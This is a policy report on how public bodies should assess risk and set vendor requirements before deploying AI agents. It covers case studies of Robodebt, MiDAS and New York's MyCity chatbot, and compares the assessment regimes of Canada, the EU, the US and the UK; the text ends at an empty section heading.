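# Risk assessment before public bodies deploy AI agents, and what to require of vendors on transparency, observability and human fallback

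## AI agents in public services and the companies that supply them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps itself, such as searching records, calling software tools or changing data. Public bodies have used AI for years to answer questions and sort files. Since 2025, a few governments have also let AI systems issue certificates, renew licences and book appointments. Private companies supply much of the technology, but the public body that runs the service is legally responsible for what happens to the people who depend on it. So before an agent works on a real case, the public body has to determine what harm it could do, what the supplier must disclose, what records to keep while it runs, and how staff will take over when it fails.

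### What makes a system an agent

Officials, companies and researchers all use the word "agent" loosely. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, group Ukraine's Diia.AI, Abu Dhabi's TAMM and Estonia's Bürokratt as "citizen agents", and argue that the term now covers systems with very different designs, owners and powers. They point to Jonathan Rystrom and co-authors, who reviewed 91 highly cited papers and found that most did not specify the AI system under study.

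A chatbot in the narrow sense only answers questions, so it would tell someone who needs proof of income which form to fill in. The OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in its register of AI policies, describes a service that instead gives users an income certificate when they type a request for one.

Rule-based automation also takes actions, but it is not an agent. A tax office's software may send a reminder on the 31st day after a missed payment because a programmer fixed every step in advance. Such software treats identical cases identically, and when a case turns up that the programmer did not foresee, it stops or gets the case wrong. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), defines an agent as software that can plan steps and use other systems to complete an assigned task. Because an agent works out its steps as it goes, it can handle a request in everyday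 words that fits no form, but nobody can write down beforehand everything it will do.

Suppose a resident writes to the city, "I've moved to Mill Lane, please move my parking permit there." Software around the agent combines this message with instructions (what the agent is for, which rules apply, when to pass a case to staff) and a list of tools, which are operations in other computer systems that the agent may call on. The software sends the combined text to a large language model, which produces text in response. The model first returns a request to run a tool that looks up the resident's permit, rather than a reply to the resident.

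The surrounding software compares that request with the agent's permissions. The agent may read the permit register but not, for example, the tax file, so the lookup goes ahead. The software adds the result to the text and sends the whole block to the model again. The model then produces a request to check whether Mill Lane lies in a permit zone, which it does. The next request is to change the address on the permit, and the permissions may block this change until an official confirms it. The model then writes the message to the resident, and the loop ends. In the simplest design, the agent's memory is that growing block of text. Some agents also store notes between tasks, for example that this resident wants letters in large print.

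An agent acts on the outside world only through tools, so ordinary software outside the model can enforce its permissions. Instructions are text that the model usually follows but sometimes does not, so telling an agent never to open the tax file is a weak way to keep it from seeing the file. RIA wants public services to treat access to information, the power to perform an action, and a person's approval or signature as separate matters. An agent that may read a file should not automatically be allowed to act on it, and even when it may act, the service still has to establish who must sign.

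### Four levels of autonomy

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* sorts agents by how much they do without a person, using meeting scheduling as its example. At level 1 (assistive), the software suggests free times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. At level 2 (semi-autonomous), it proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval. At level 3 (high autonomy), a person gives one broad instruction, to set up a meeting with three named colleagues next week, and the system books it using the permissions it has, logs what it did and notifies the user. At level 4 (adaptive autonomy), it keeps watching the participants' calendars, proposes or makes changes within set limits when someone's availability changes, and hands exceptions to a person.

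The scale is useful, but it combines who starts a task with how far the agent goes before it checks back with a human, which Parazzoli and Monge treat separately. A Level 3 agent waits for an instruction, while a Level 4 agent does not need a new one. A system can also start many tasks but complete few of them, for instance by alerting people to a debt and leaving the payment to them.

A level also describes a single action better than a whole product. The parking agent above, for example, might look up permits at level 3 and change them at level 2. If a company tells a public body that its agent "runs at level 2", it makes sense to ask which actions that level applies to.

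### What is in service in late 2026

The Government of Canada considers agents often best suited to narrowly defined internal work, with public servants making the final decisions. Ukraine and Abu Dhabi have introduced agents for the public to use. Systems can be roughly sorted by whether they inform, prepare or act. A system informs if it only gives people information, prepares if it readies a step for a person to complete, and acts if it issues a document, changes a record or moves money itself.

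Diia.AI informs, prepares or acts, depending on the service. It is part of Diia, the Ukrainian state's app and web portal, and opened on the portal in September 2025. At launch it could complete one service in the chat, the income certificate. For everything else it gave guidance, which covered more than 150 services according to *A global case study from Google* by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. In May 2026 the ministry brought it to the mobile app as an open beta, a public test of an unfinished product. There it acts by issuing residency certificates for adults and children, according to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). For traffic fines it prepares the payment by notifying the driver in the chat and supplying a payment link, and the driver pays.

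RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reported more than 200,000 users by March 2026 and just over 6,000 certificates, or roughly three certificates for every hundred users. Most people seem to have been asking questions. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*, published in November 2026, gives the ministry's figure of 3 million people using the mobile agent in its first month. The ministry counts the portal assistant separately, at 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people. These figures count users and messages, but the number of completed services would be more useful to a public body. Next, the ministry wants Diia to use data in state registers to offer people benefits and programmes they haven't asked for. InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для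 громадян* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first such offer.

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in letting software initiate public services. In 2024, TAMM, its single app for government services, gained an AI assistant, which at first answered questions and made recommendations. A year later, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced that the assistant could complete many services itself, and added AutoGov, a function that renews licences, pays utility bills and books routine health appointments in the background. Wesam Lootah, a senior official, told Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, that AutoGov detects when a licence renewal is coming up, checks eligibility and coordinates the government bodies involved. The resident sets preferences and consents once. Ruba Al Hassan, another senior official, told Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5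 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, that AutoGov is optional. AutoGov is at or near level 4 on the Canadian scale.

Lootah reports that TAMM has more than 4.5 million users and handles 17 million transactions a year, "96 per cent of them completed autonomously". Lootah does not define "autonomously", and the word could equally describe a simple rule-based renewal. In January, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) had reported a total of 1.9 million cases completed through conversational AI. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap between them suggests that much of TAMM's automation is not done by agents in the sense used here.

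RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes Bürokratt, Estonia's network of assistants on public bodies' websites, as a helper that finds information about services and directs people to a customer service representative when it gets stuck. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), last updated on 24 November 2026, lists it as active, with 22 public-sector service environments using it as of March. Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, reports that Bürokratt is moving from hand-written questions and answers to language models, and that agents able to file an application or make a booking are on its roadmap. Estonia is also still developing its rules for agents that act. RIA's Aruait project, with a budget of €1 million, runs from May 2026 to April 2028 and will test one complete service process. In June, the prime minister backed a plan for digital identities under which AI could act for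 people and companies within defined limits, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026).

It is less clear whether public bodies in the UK and the United States have live agents. On 20 November 2026 the UK government announced that its engineers would build tools to guide young people towards jobs and training, but those tools are still to come (Cabinet Office, *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work*, 2026). For the United States, Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, cites 3,611 uses of AI across 56 government bodies in 2025 in his RBC-Ukraine column *Епоха AI-агентів* ("The age of AI agents"). That second-hand count covers AI of every kind and does not show how many of the systems act on citizens' cases. Neither example shows that these countries have no live agents.

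### The supply chain

Four parties usually stand behind an agent. The public buyer is the public body that buys it and answers in law for the service. The vendor holds the contract with the public buyer, and is often an integrator, a company that assembles other firms' products into a working system. The model provider develops the underlying AI model and may have no contract with the public buyer at all. The cloud host owns the computers on which everything runs. What each can see and change varies with the contract and the technical set-up, but a common arrangement looks like this:

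| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Public buyer | Case records, complaints, and as much of the agent's activity as the vendor shares | The rules of the service; the agent's permissions, if it controls them |
| Vendor or integrator | Instructions, tools, and the record of the agent's steps | Instructions, tools, and which model the agent uses |
| Model provider | How it trained and tested the model; the text sent to the model, if it also runs it | The model's behaviour, its safety filters, and the date on which an old version disappears |
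| Cloud host | Servers, storage and traffic; the content too, unless encryption prevents it | Capacity, the location of the data, and the security of the machines |

A new version from the model provider can change how the agent handles a case, even when neither the public buyer nor the vendor has changed anything. The public buyer has to explain the result to the citizen, although it is the party furthest from the cause. Running the model on the public buyer's or vendor's own machines avoids much of this problem, but it takes more work and sometimes means using a weaker model.

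Real supply chains are less tidy than the table. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation works directly with Google, which supplies both the Gemini model and Vertex AI, the cloud platform for running it. The ministry says that personal data stays out of the public Gemini model and within "Diia's secured perimeter", but does not explain where that perimeter ends when the platform belongs to Google. A public buyer in the same position would want a diagram showing this. Ukraine is also developing its own language model, Siaivo, with the telecoms company Kyivstar, and the ministry has cited data protection and national security as reasons for building AI under national control.

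TAMM's partners are Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42, which provides the Arabic-language model, according to Apolitical. The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi launched a venture in October 2026 to offer its technology to other governments. Those governments would be buying from an arm of another state. Bürokratt is closer to public ownership. RIA manages it, the code is open, and it runs in Estonia's State Cloud for about €150 per institution per month, with extra charges for language models. But private firms built part of it, and one of them, Introduct, still provides support.

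Sometimes the model provider sells directly to government. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Partnerships* page announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, that gives government partners a 40% discount on Claude models. A public body that buys this way deals with the company that can change the model, but it may have to do the integrator's work itself.

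People already use their own AI tools to deal with public bodies. Parazzoli and Monge distinguish these agents, deployed "onto" government, from those deployed by it. A public body did not buy these outside agents, so it has no vendor to question and cannot test them before launch. RIA's Aruait project is mainly about this situation. A public body can set conditions for an agent it buys if it does so at the right time.

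### The stages of a purchase

Names and legal rules differ between countries, but a public purchase generally has six stages. The first is a market enquiry, in which the public body, before committing to anything, asks companies what exists and what they could deliver. RIA plans one for Aruait but had not set a date as of October 2026. The buyer then writes a specification of what it wants. For an agent, this has to cover the results it should produce and the actions it may and may not take. At the award stage, the buyer compares the bids, chooses a vendor and signs the contract. The buyer loses much of its bargaining power once it signs, so important demands, such as access to the record of the agent's steps, belong in the documents before then.

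After delivery, the buyer runs an acceptance test, which the system must pass before the buyer accepts it or pays. With conventional software, the hardest technical scrutiny is often over by this point. An agent's model may change a few months later, so more of the checking happens during contract management, the long period when the service is running and the buyer monitors performance, handles incidents and agrees changes. The last stage is exit, when the contract ends and the work moves to another vendor or back to staff. By then, the agent's instructions, connections to other systems and stored memory may be worth more to the service than the model, which the buyer could replace. If the vendor holds them and the contract does not require it to hand them over, the public body has to rebuild them.

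## Why errors in public services do more harm than errors in a shop

When a shop's ordering software goes wrong, customers can usually buy the same thing elsewhere, and the lost sales give the shop a reason to fix it. Someone whose unemployment benefit stops because of a software error cannot get it from another provider. This difference is the starting point of the argument for stricter controls on AI in public services.

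**People cannot take their case elsewhere.** Usually only one office pays a given benefit, so the office never sees the loss of customers that would warn a shop of a problem. The office also may not stop serving the people its software handles badly. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) counts the duty to serve all citizens equitably among the constraints on public bodies, even where serving fewer people would be more efficient.

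**People who meet the conditions for a benefit have a legal right to it.** An office must give them notice, reasons and a chance to object before it takes money back. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people who say the state took their property without notice or a hearing can sue it for damages.

**Many people who rely on public services are in urgent need.** A refund next year does little for someone whose rent is due on Friday. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia observed that many people facing unlawful debt demands could hardly afford to pay, and pointed to the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between them and the government.

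**One fault repeats across thousands of cases.** A caseworker who misreads a rule gets their own files wrong, but colleagues may still apply it correctly. A program with the same error gets every similar file wrong.

If all four premises hold, a public body cannot rely on customers leaving or individual complaints to expose a fault. Its officials must be able to detect errors themselves and serve people without the system while they fix it. Some of the premises can also hold for private companies. A town may have only one electricity supplier, and a bank's software also repeats its mistakes. All four tend to hold for benefits offices, but the argument is weaker for public services where they do not, such as a website that answers general questions.

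### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, from about July 2015 to November 2019. The software took a benefit recipient's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software would assign them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they would appear to have A$13,000 of undeclared income. Unless recipients could explain such a gap, the department demanded benefits back.

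By the end of 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The unlawful debts totalled at least A$1.763 billion and involved about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government collected about A$751 million of that money, partly by deducting it from later benefits and taking people's tax refunds.

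The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone, so the legal failure rate for those debts was 100%, although the court did not give the error as a percentage. Even so, when officials recalculated the debts by another method, they found that some people had been overpaid and owed as much as the government had collected, or more.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left averaging out. The Department of Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, but resumed it after the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford*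 (2026) that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's chief legal advisers, told the government in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. By then the scheme had been launched more than four years earlier, and people inside government had known of the problem for most of that time.

People could step in, but only one case at a time. The scheme went through several versions, some with more staff involvement than others, according to BTW Media. Recipients could send in evidence of their earnings, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging when individuals appealed, but the department kept issuing debts on the same basis. Many recipients would have struggled to reach an appeal because the letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, as UTS's *Reflections on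 Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of such failures.

The government paid A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second, worth up to A$548.5 million more. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had contributed to that death. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

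### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013 to find and punish benefit fraud. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". According to the court, when an employer's wage records did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic mail had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. The agency's rules treated a failure to reply as deliberate fraud, and treated certain answers the same way even when the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.

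The software then issued a notice demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it began collecting the money from their tax refunds and wages. One woman missed a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account after she stopped claiming. More than a year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

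Many of the mismatches came from averaging income, as in Australia. The software spread a claimant's quarterly income evenly across every week, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them, as an earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains. In one batch of 6,872 fraud findings that the agency later reversed, 72% resulted from averaging, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

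The best error figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The cases in question involved 49,910 people, and the agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency first decided the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
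| Started by software, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to roughly 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the findings reviewed. Press reports often give 93%, but the Associated Press (2017) traces that figure to a first review of 22,427 automated decisions, so the later figure is better to cite. Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. A fraud finding depended on intent, which the software could not determine.

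The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after the earliest cases in the review, and took another two years to finish checking the cases. People outside the agency had noticed signs of a problem sooner. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015), a public broadcaster, that fraud cases had jumped around the time the agency began using the system. A chart of fraud findings per month would probably have shown the same increase.

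Staff could carry out almost every step themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software, which may be one reason the agency later reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator. The gap between 44% and 85% suggests that human review helped, though the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the software recommended, but the agency let the software decide. However, CSG had also recommended spreading earnings, and wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, though that reluctance had probably protected some innocent people.

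Even claimants who objected in time could lose money. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case, protested on time against a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. The agency took his tax refund the following June and declared its findings void only in September. Those who sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The class action could include only people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015, which left out many of the earliest victims (State of Michigan, 2022). In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

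A private vendor, FAST Enterprises, built the software, but the agency wrote the rules that treated a failure to respond as fraud, so a stricter contract would not have fixed the problem.

### MyCity

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's cloud AI service, only gave information. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) reports that in March 2024 a commissioner who had championed the chatbot recalled that Air Canada was sued after its own chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said. Later that month, The Markup and THE CITY, another newsroom, revealed that the MyCity chatbot was wrongly telling employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city kept it online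 and added a warning not to treat its answers as professional advice, but the chatbot told reporters who asked that they could use it for professional business advice.

It is not clear how many people acted on a wrong answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) counts more than 2,200 questions to the chatbot in July and August 2025. The city's technology office claimed that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, recalculated accuracy using all the questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. In the office's own analysis, the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have handled.

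User ratings can support very different conclusions, depending on the calculation. Of the 70 people who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, 50 (71%) chose down. The technology office preferred to divide negative ratings by all responses, which gave about 2%. Neither figure is an error rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to click, and users who don't click may still have received a wrong answer.

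Reporters exposed the errors about six months after launch, and the chatbot stayed up for another 22 months. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings, and the city had taken it down by 4 February. Users could always check its answers on the city's other websites, and it made no decisions about anyone. MyCity was therefore by far the mildest of the three failures, although a restaurant owner who followed its advice on tips would still have broken the law.

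City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the city still uses AI elsewhere and is expanding a trial of AI traffic sensors. A law passed in 2025 requires a new office to assess city agencies' algorithms and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, with $1.4 million budgeted for six staff, but in July there was still no sign of it.

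### What carries over to AI agents

None of these systems was an AI agent, since Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules and MyCity could not act on a case. Their clearest lessons still apply, because they concern decisions that a public body would also have to make for an agent. A more capable model would not have made Robodebt lawful. An agent that writes to claimants and closes the case when they don't reply would repeat the worst feature of MiDAS, even if its letters were well written. An official who checked the agent's proposals against the same faulty wage figures would miss many of the same errors.

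An AI agent may not repeat its errors as consistently as a fixed rule does, because it may treat two identical cases differently. The New York auditors saw a mild form of this when they asked the chatbot the same question about business waste twice and got a refusal, then a detailed answer. Robodebt's rule failed in the same way every time, so once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could look for every debt based on it and repay the money. With an agent, one bad case may not show who else was affected, so officials need a record of what it did in each case. They also cannot find its faults just by reading the rules, whereas a careful reader could have found the fault in the Robodebt formula.

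An agent might make some faults of the older systems easier to avoid. MiDAS offered people multiple-choice answers, while an agent could read a claimant's own explanation and ask for a payslip. Public bodies would need to test whether it does so reliably.

A well-documented failure of an agent in a live public service would be better evidence than any of these three cases. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) criticises automated assessments in Australia that a reviewer can only send back for the system to decide again. These decisions have no human fallback, but the system may not be an agent. The usage figures from Ukraine and Abu Dhabi do not show how often those agents make mistakes. A lack of reported serious failures would be weak reassurance, given how long Robodebt and MiDAS ran.

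### The comparison with the existing service

People who favour automation can reply that no benefits office meets the standard set here for AI. Officials lose files, misread rules, take months to answer and treat some groups worse than others. Claimants cannot escape those errors either, and a public body that refuses a better system leaves them with the worse one. Gray, the critic of MiDAS, accepted part of this argument. He told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators can be a good thing because computers are more efficient and consistent. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry, also thought automation could make decisions more consistent and accurate "when done well".

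Michigan's figures give this reply some support. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had switched off automatic fraud decisions, administrative law judges reversed or changed its decision in 41% of all cases. This figure can't be taken as the staff's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and often bring new facts to the hearing. Some of the decisions may also date from the MiDAS period. Still, a figure this high suggests that staff also made a significant number of errors when deciding cases by hand.

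So a new system should be compared with the existing service on both how often it makes mistakes and how long they last. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff decide 10,000 claims a month and get 6% wrong, and that each mistake lasts four weeks before someone corrects it. Those 600 mistakes leave people living with wrong decisions for a total of 2,400 weeks. A new system gets only 3% wrong, but its mistakes last 26 weeks because nobody is looking for them and the phone line has closed. Its 300 mistakes cause 7,800 weeks of harm. To do no worse than the staff, it would have to correct its mistakes within eight weeks.

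Errors can also fall mainly on particular groups, so software can discriminate without anyone intending it. Averaging did little harm to people on steady wages but harmed those with casual or seasonal work, so a good overall accuracy rate could have hidden a group for whom the method was nearly always wrong. The MyCity chatbot gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when auditors wrote "5 year old kid". The Comptroller warned that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

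The comparison weakens the case for keeping AI out of public services until it stops making mistakes. A public body can reasonably launch a system that makes fewer mistakes than the current service, or one that makes no more if the people affected get help faster. Officials still need to be able to see errors and work without the system, because these abilities largely determine how long a mistake lasts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar safeguards for automated decisions, including a clear path to review, rules that independent experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit the systems.

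The public body therefore also has to measure its existing service before it changes anything, including how often staff get cases wrong, how long corrections take and which groups fare worst. It may be too late to find this out once the agent is running and experienced staff have moved on.

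## What a preventive risk assessment is and when the law requires one

A preventive risk assessment is a written judgement of the harm an AI agent could do and the controls that would limit it. A public body makes it before the agent handles live cases. The parking agent described earlier is meant to move a resident's permit to a new address in minutes instead of days. One possible harm is that it moves the wrong permit and a resident who has paid gets fined. The control is to have an official confirm each change. Some risk remains, because an official with 200 changes to confirm in a morning will probably miss some errors. A named official then decides whether to launch the agent, restrict it (for example, to looking permits up) or refuse it.

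Without a signed decision, an assessment is only advice, like the lawyers' warning that preceded Robodebt. A signature would have identified one official as responsible for responding to that warning, though it would not have made income averaging lawful.

### How it differs from other checks

Public bodies and their suppliers already carry out several checks that can look like a preventive risk assessment. One is a model evaluation, often run by the model provider, which measures how well an AI model performs on test tasks. It provides little information about a particular service, because the same model may draft letters in one office and stop payments in another. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that tests should cover the whole system on its actual task and allow comparison with the staff who do the work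 now.

A data protection impact assessment deals with the risks of using personal data. European law requires one when that use is likely to put people's rights at high risk, so it overlaps with a preventive risk assessment. But an agent can handle personal data lawfully and still misread the rules on who qualifies for a benefit. In a security authorisation, an official accepts the risk of attack or failure before a system joins the government's network. This doesn't establish that the system's decisions are lawful, and Robodebt would have been unlawful however secure its servers were.

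An audit usually examines a system already in use. For example, New York's Comptroller published the audit of the MyCity chatbot about two years after the chatbot launched. A preventive risk assessment has to come before any live use, including a small-scale pilot. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a pilot as full production if its results contribute to decisions about real people. A trial on sample data affects nobody, and its results can be used in the assessment.

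### Canada

Canada has required assessments for new federal systems since April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for completing the assessment and publishing the results before the system goes live. About 97 federal institutions have to comply, but the Canada Revenue Agency, provinces and cities do not.

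The directive covers even software that only helps an official decide, for example by summarising a client's file. It does not cover a chatbot that directs people to government websites, or software that automates a calculation or a straightforward legal rule. A department might have tried to claim that Robodebt's averaging was an exempt calculation, although the formula replaced a judgement about what someone had actually earned.

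Departments complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about controls. They do so when design begins and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. Their answers determine the system's impact level, from I to IV, which is separate from the four levels of autonomy for agents. From level II, qualified experts must review the system, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The directive's text before June 2025 required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV, and required approval from the head of the department for a level III system and from the Treasury Board for a level IV one. *Progress on AI in government* reports that the June 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on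 testing.

One weakness of the scoring is that reported controls can lower a system's level. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, and a system with more than half of them reaches level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for controls, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A system with 90 risk points, or 53%, would be at level III, but with enough reported controls its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at level II. Under the older text, the system would then no longer have needed the department head's approval or a human to make the final decision.

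The other weakness is that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about controls, because the department gets no credit, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer. In the same example, six points' worth of unknown answers would also lower the system to level II. A vendor that refuses to explain how its product works could therefore get a lower rating than one that answers every question.

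### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many high-risk systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Article 27* places the duty on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, if it is a public body or a private company providing a public service. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives social services and housing as examples of such services. A city therefore cannot leave the assessment entirely to its vendor, although in similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's developer.

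Article 27 requires the deployer to assess the system before first using it, send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, and update the information when it changes. A separate provision requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. But Article 27 does not require anyone to approve the system, so a public body could report serious risks to the authority and still launch it, unless another law prohibited this.

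Vendors also have some influence over whether the duty applies. A system in one of the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, and its developer is the first to judge whether it does. The developer must document its reasons, and the authorities can ask to see them. A public buyer should also ask for them before accepting that no assessment is necessary.

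### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must assess such a system before they deploy it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk. An agency that cannot meet the memorandum's minimum practices must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind states or cities, and it exempts some small, time-limited pilots to which Canada's directive would apply in full.

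The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) is guidance, with no penalty for departments that ignore it. A team drawn from several professions scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two scores. It compares the result with the department's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk senior leaders have agreed to accept. The team can then avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to another party or accept it. A public body can transfer some of the cost of a failure to a vendor, but it remains answerable to the people affected, such as someone whose benefit payments stopped.

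Multiplying the scores gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same total as a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1), so a department should look at the two scores separately. It also has to decide whether to measure likelihood per case or per day. An error that affects 1% of cases is "rare" on the toolkit's scale when measured per case, but in a service with several hundred cases a day, it is almost certain to happen on any given day.

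| Regime | Who assesses | When | What becomes public | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: directive | Federal department; a senior official is responsible | At the start of design, before launch, on a schedule and after changes | Final results of the assessment | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board under financial administration law |
| EU: Article 27 | Public body or private provider of a public service | Before first use; update when facts change | Summary in the EU database | Penalties set by each member state, which also decides how far to fine public bodies |
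| US: M-25-21 | Federal agency | Before deployment, with periodic updates | Yearly list of AI uses; summaries of waivers | The agency must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
| UK: toolkit | Project team, ideally led by an AI governance officer | From the first idea to retirement | Nothing under the toolkit itself | Nothing under the toolkit itself; other laws still apply |

The US memorandum sets the clearest consequence for failure, and Canada publishes the most about each system. A city not bound by any of these rules could combine the two by publishing its assessment and committing to switch the agent off if the controls are not in place.

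### The EU dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The duty in Article 27 was also postponed, so no public body in the EU yet has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act.

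For systems already in use on 2 December 2027, the rules apply only once the design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation extends this grace period to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor could therefore claim the grace period for an agent that a city buys in 2029. The regulation does not settle whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change of design. For an agent, it often should count as one, since the new model can change how the agent handles every case.

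The amendments also reduced duplication by letting a public body copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them. The duty to carry out a data protection assessment already applies, so a city that launches an agent in 2027 may still have to assess it under data protection law.

The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. If Raposo is right, public bodies will face the same burden in December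 2027. A public body that waits until then to learn how to assess an agent will have signed contracts in the meantime that may be hard to change.

### The case for assessing early

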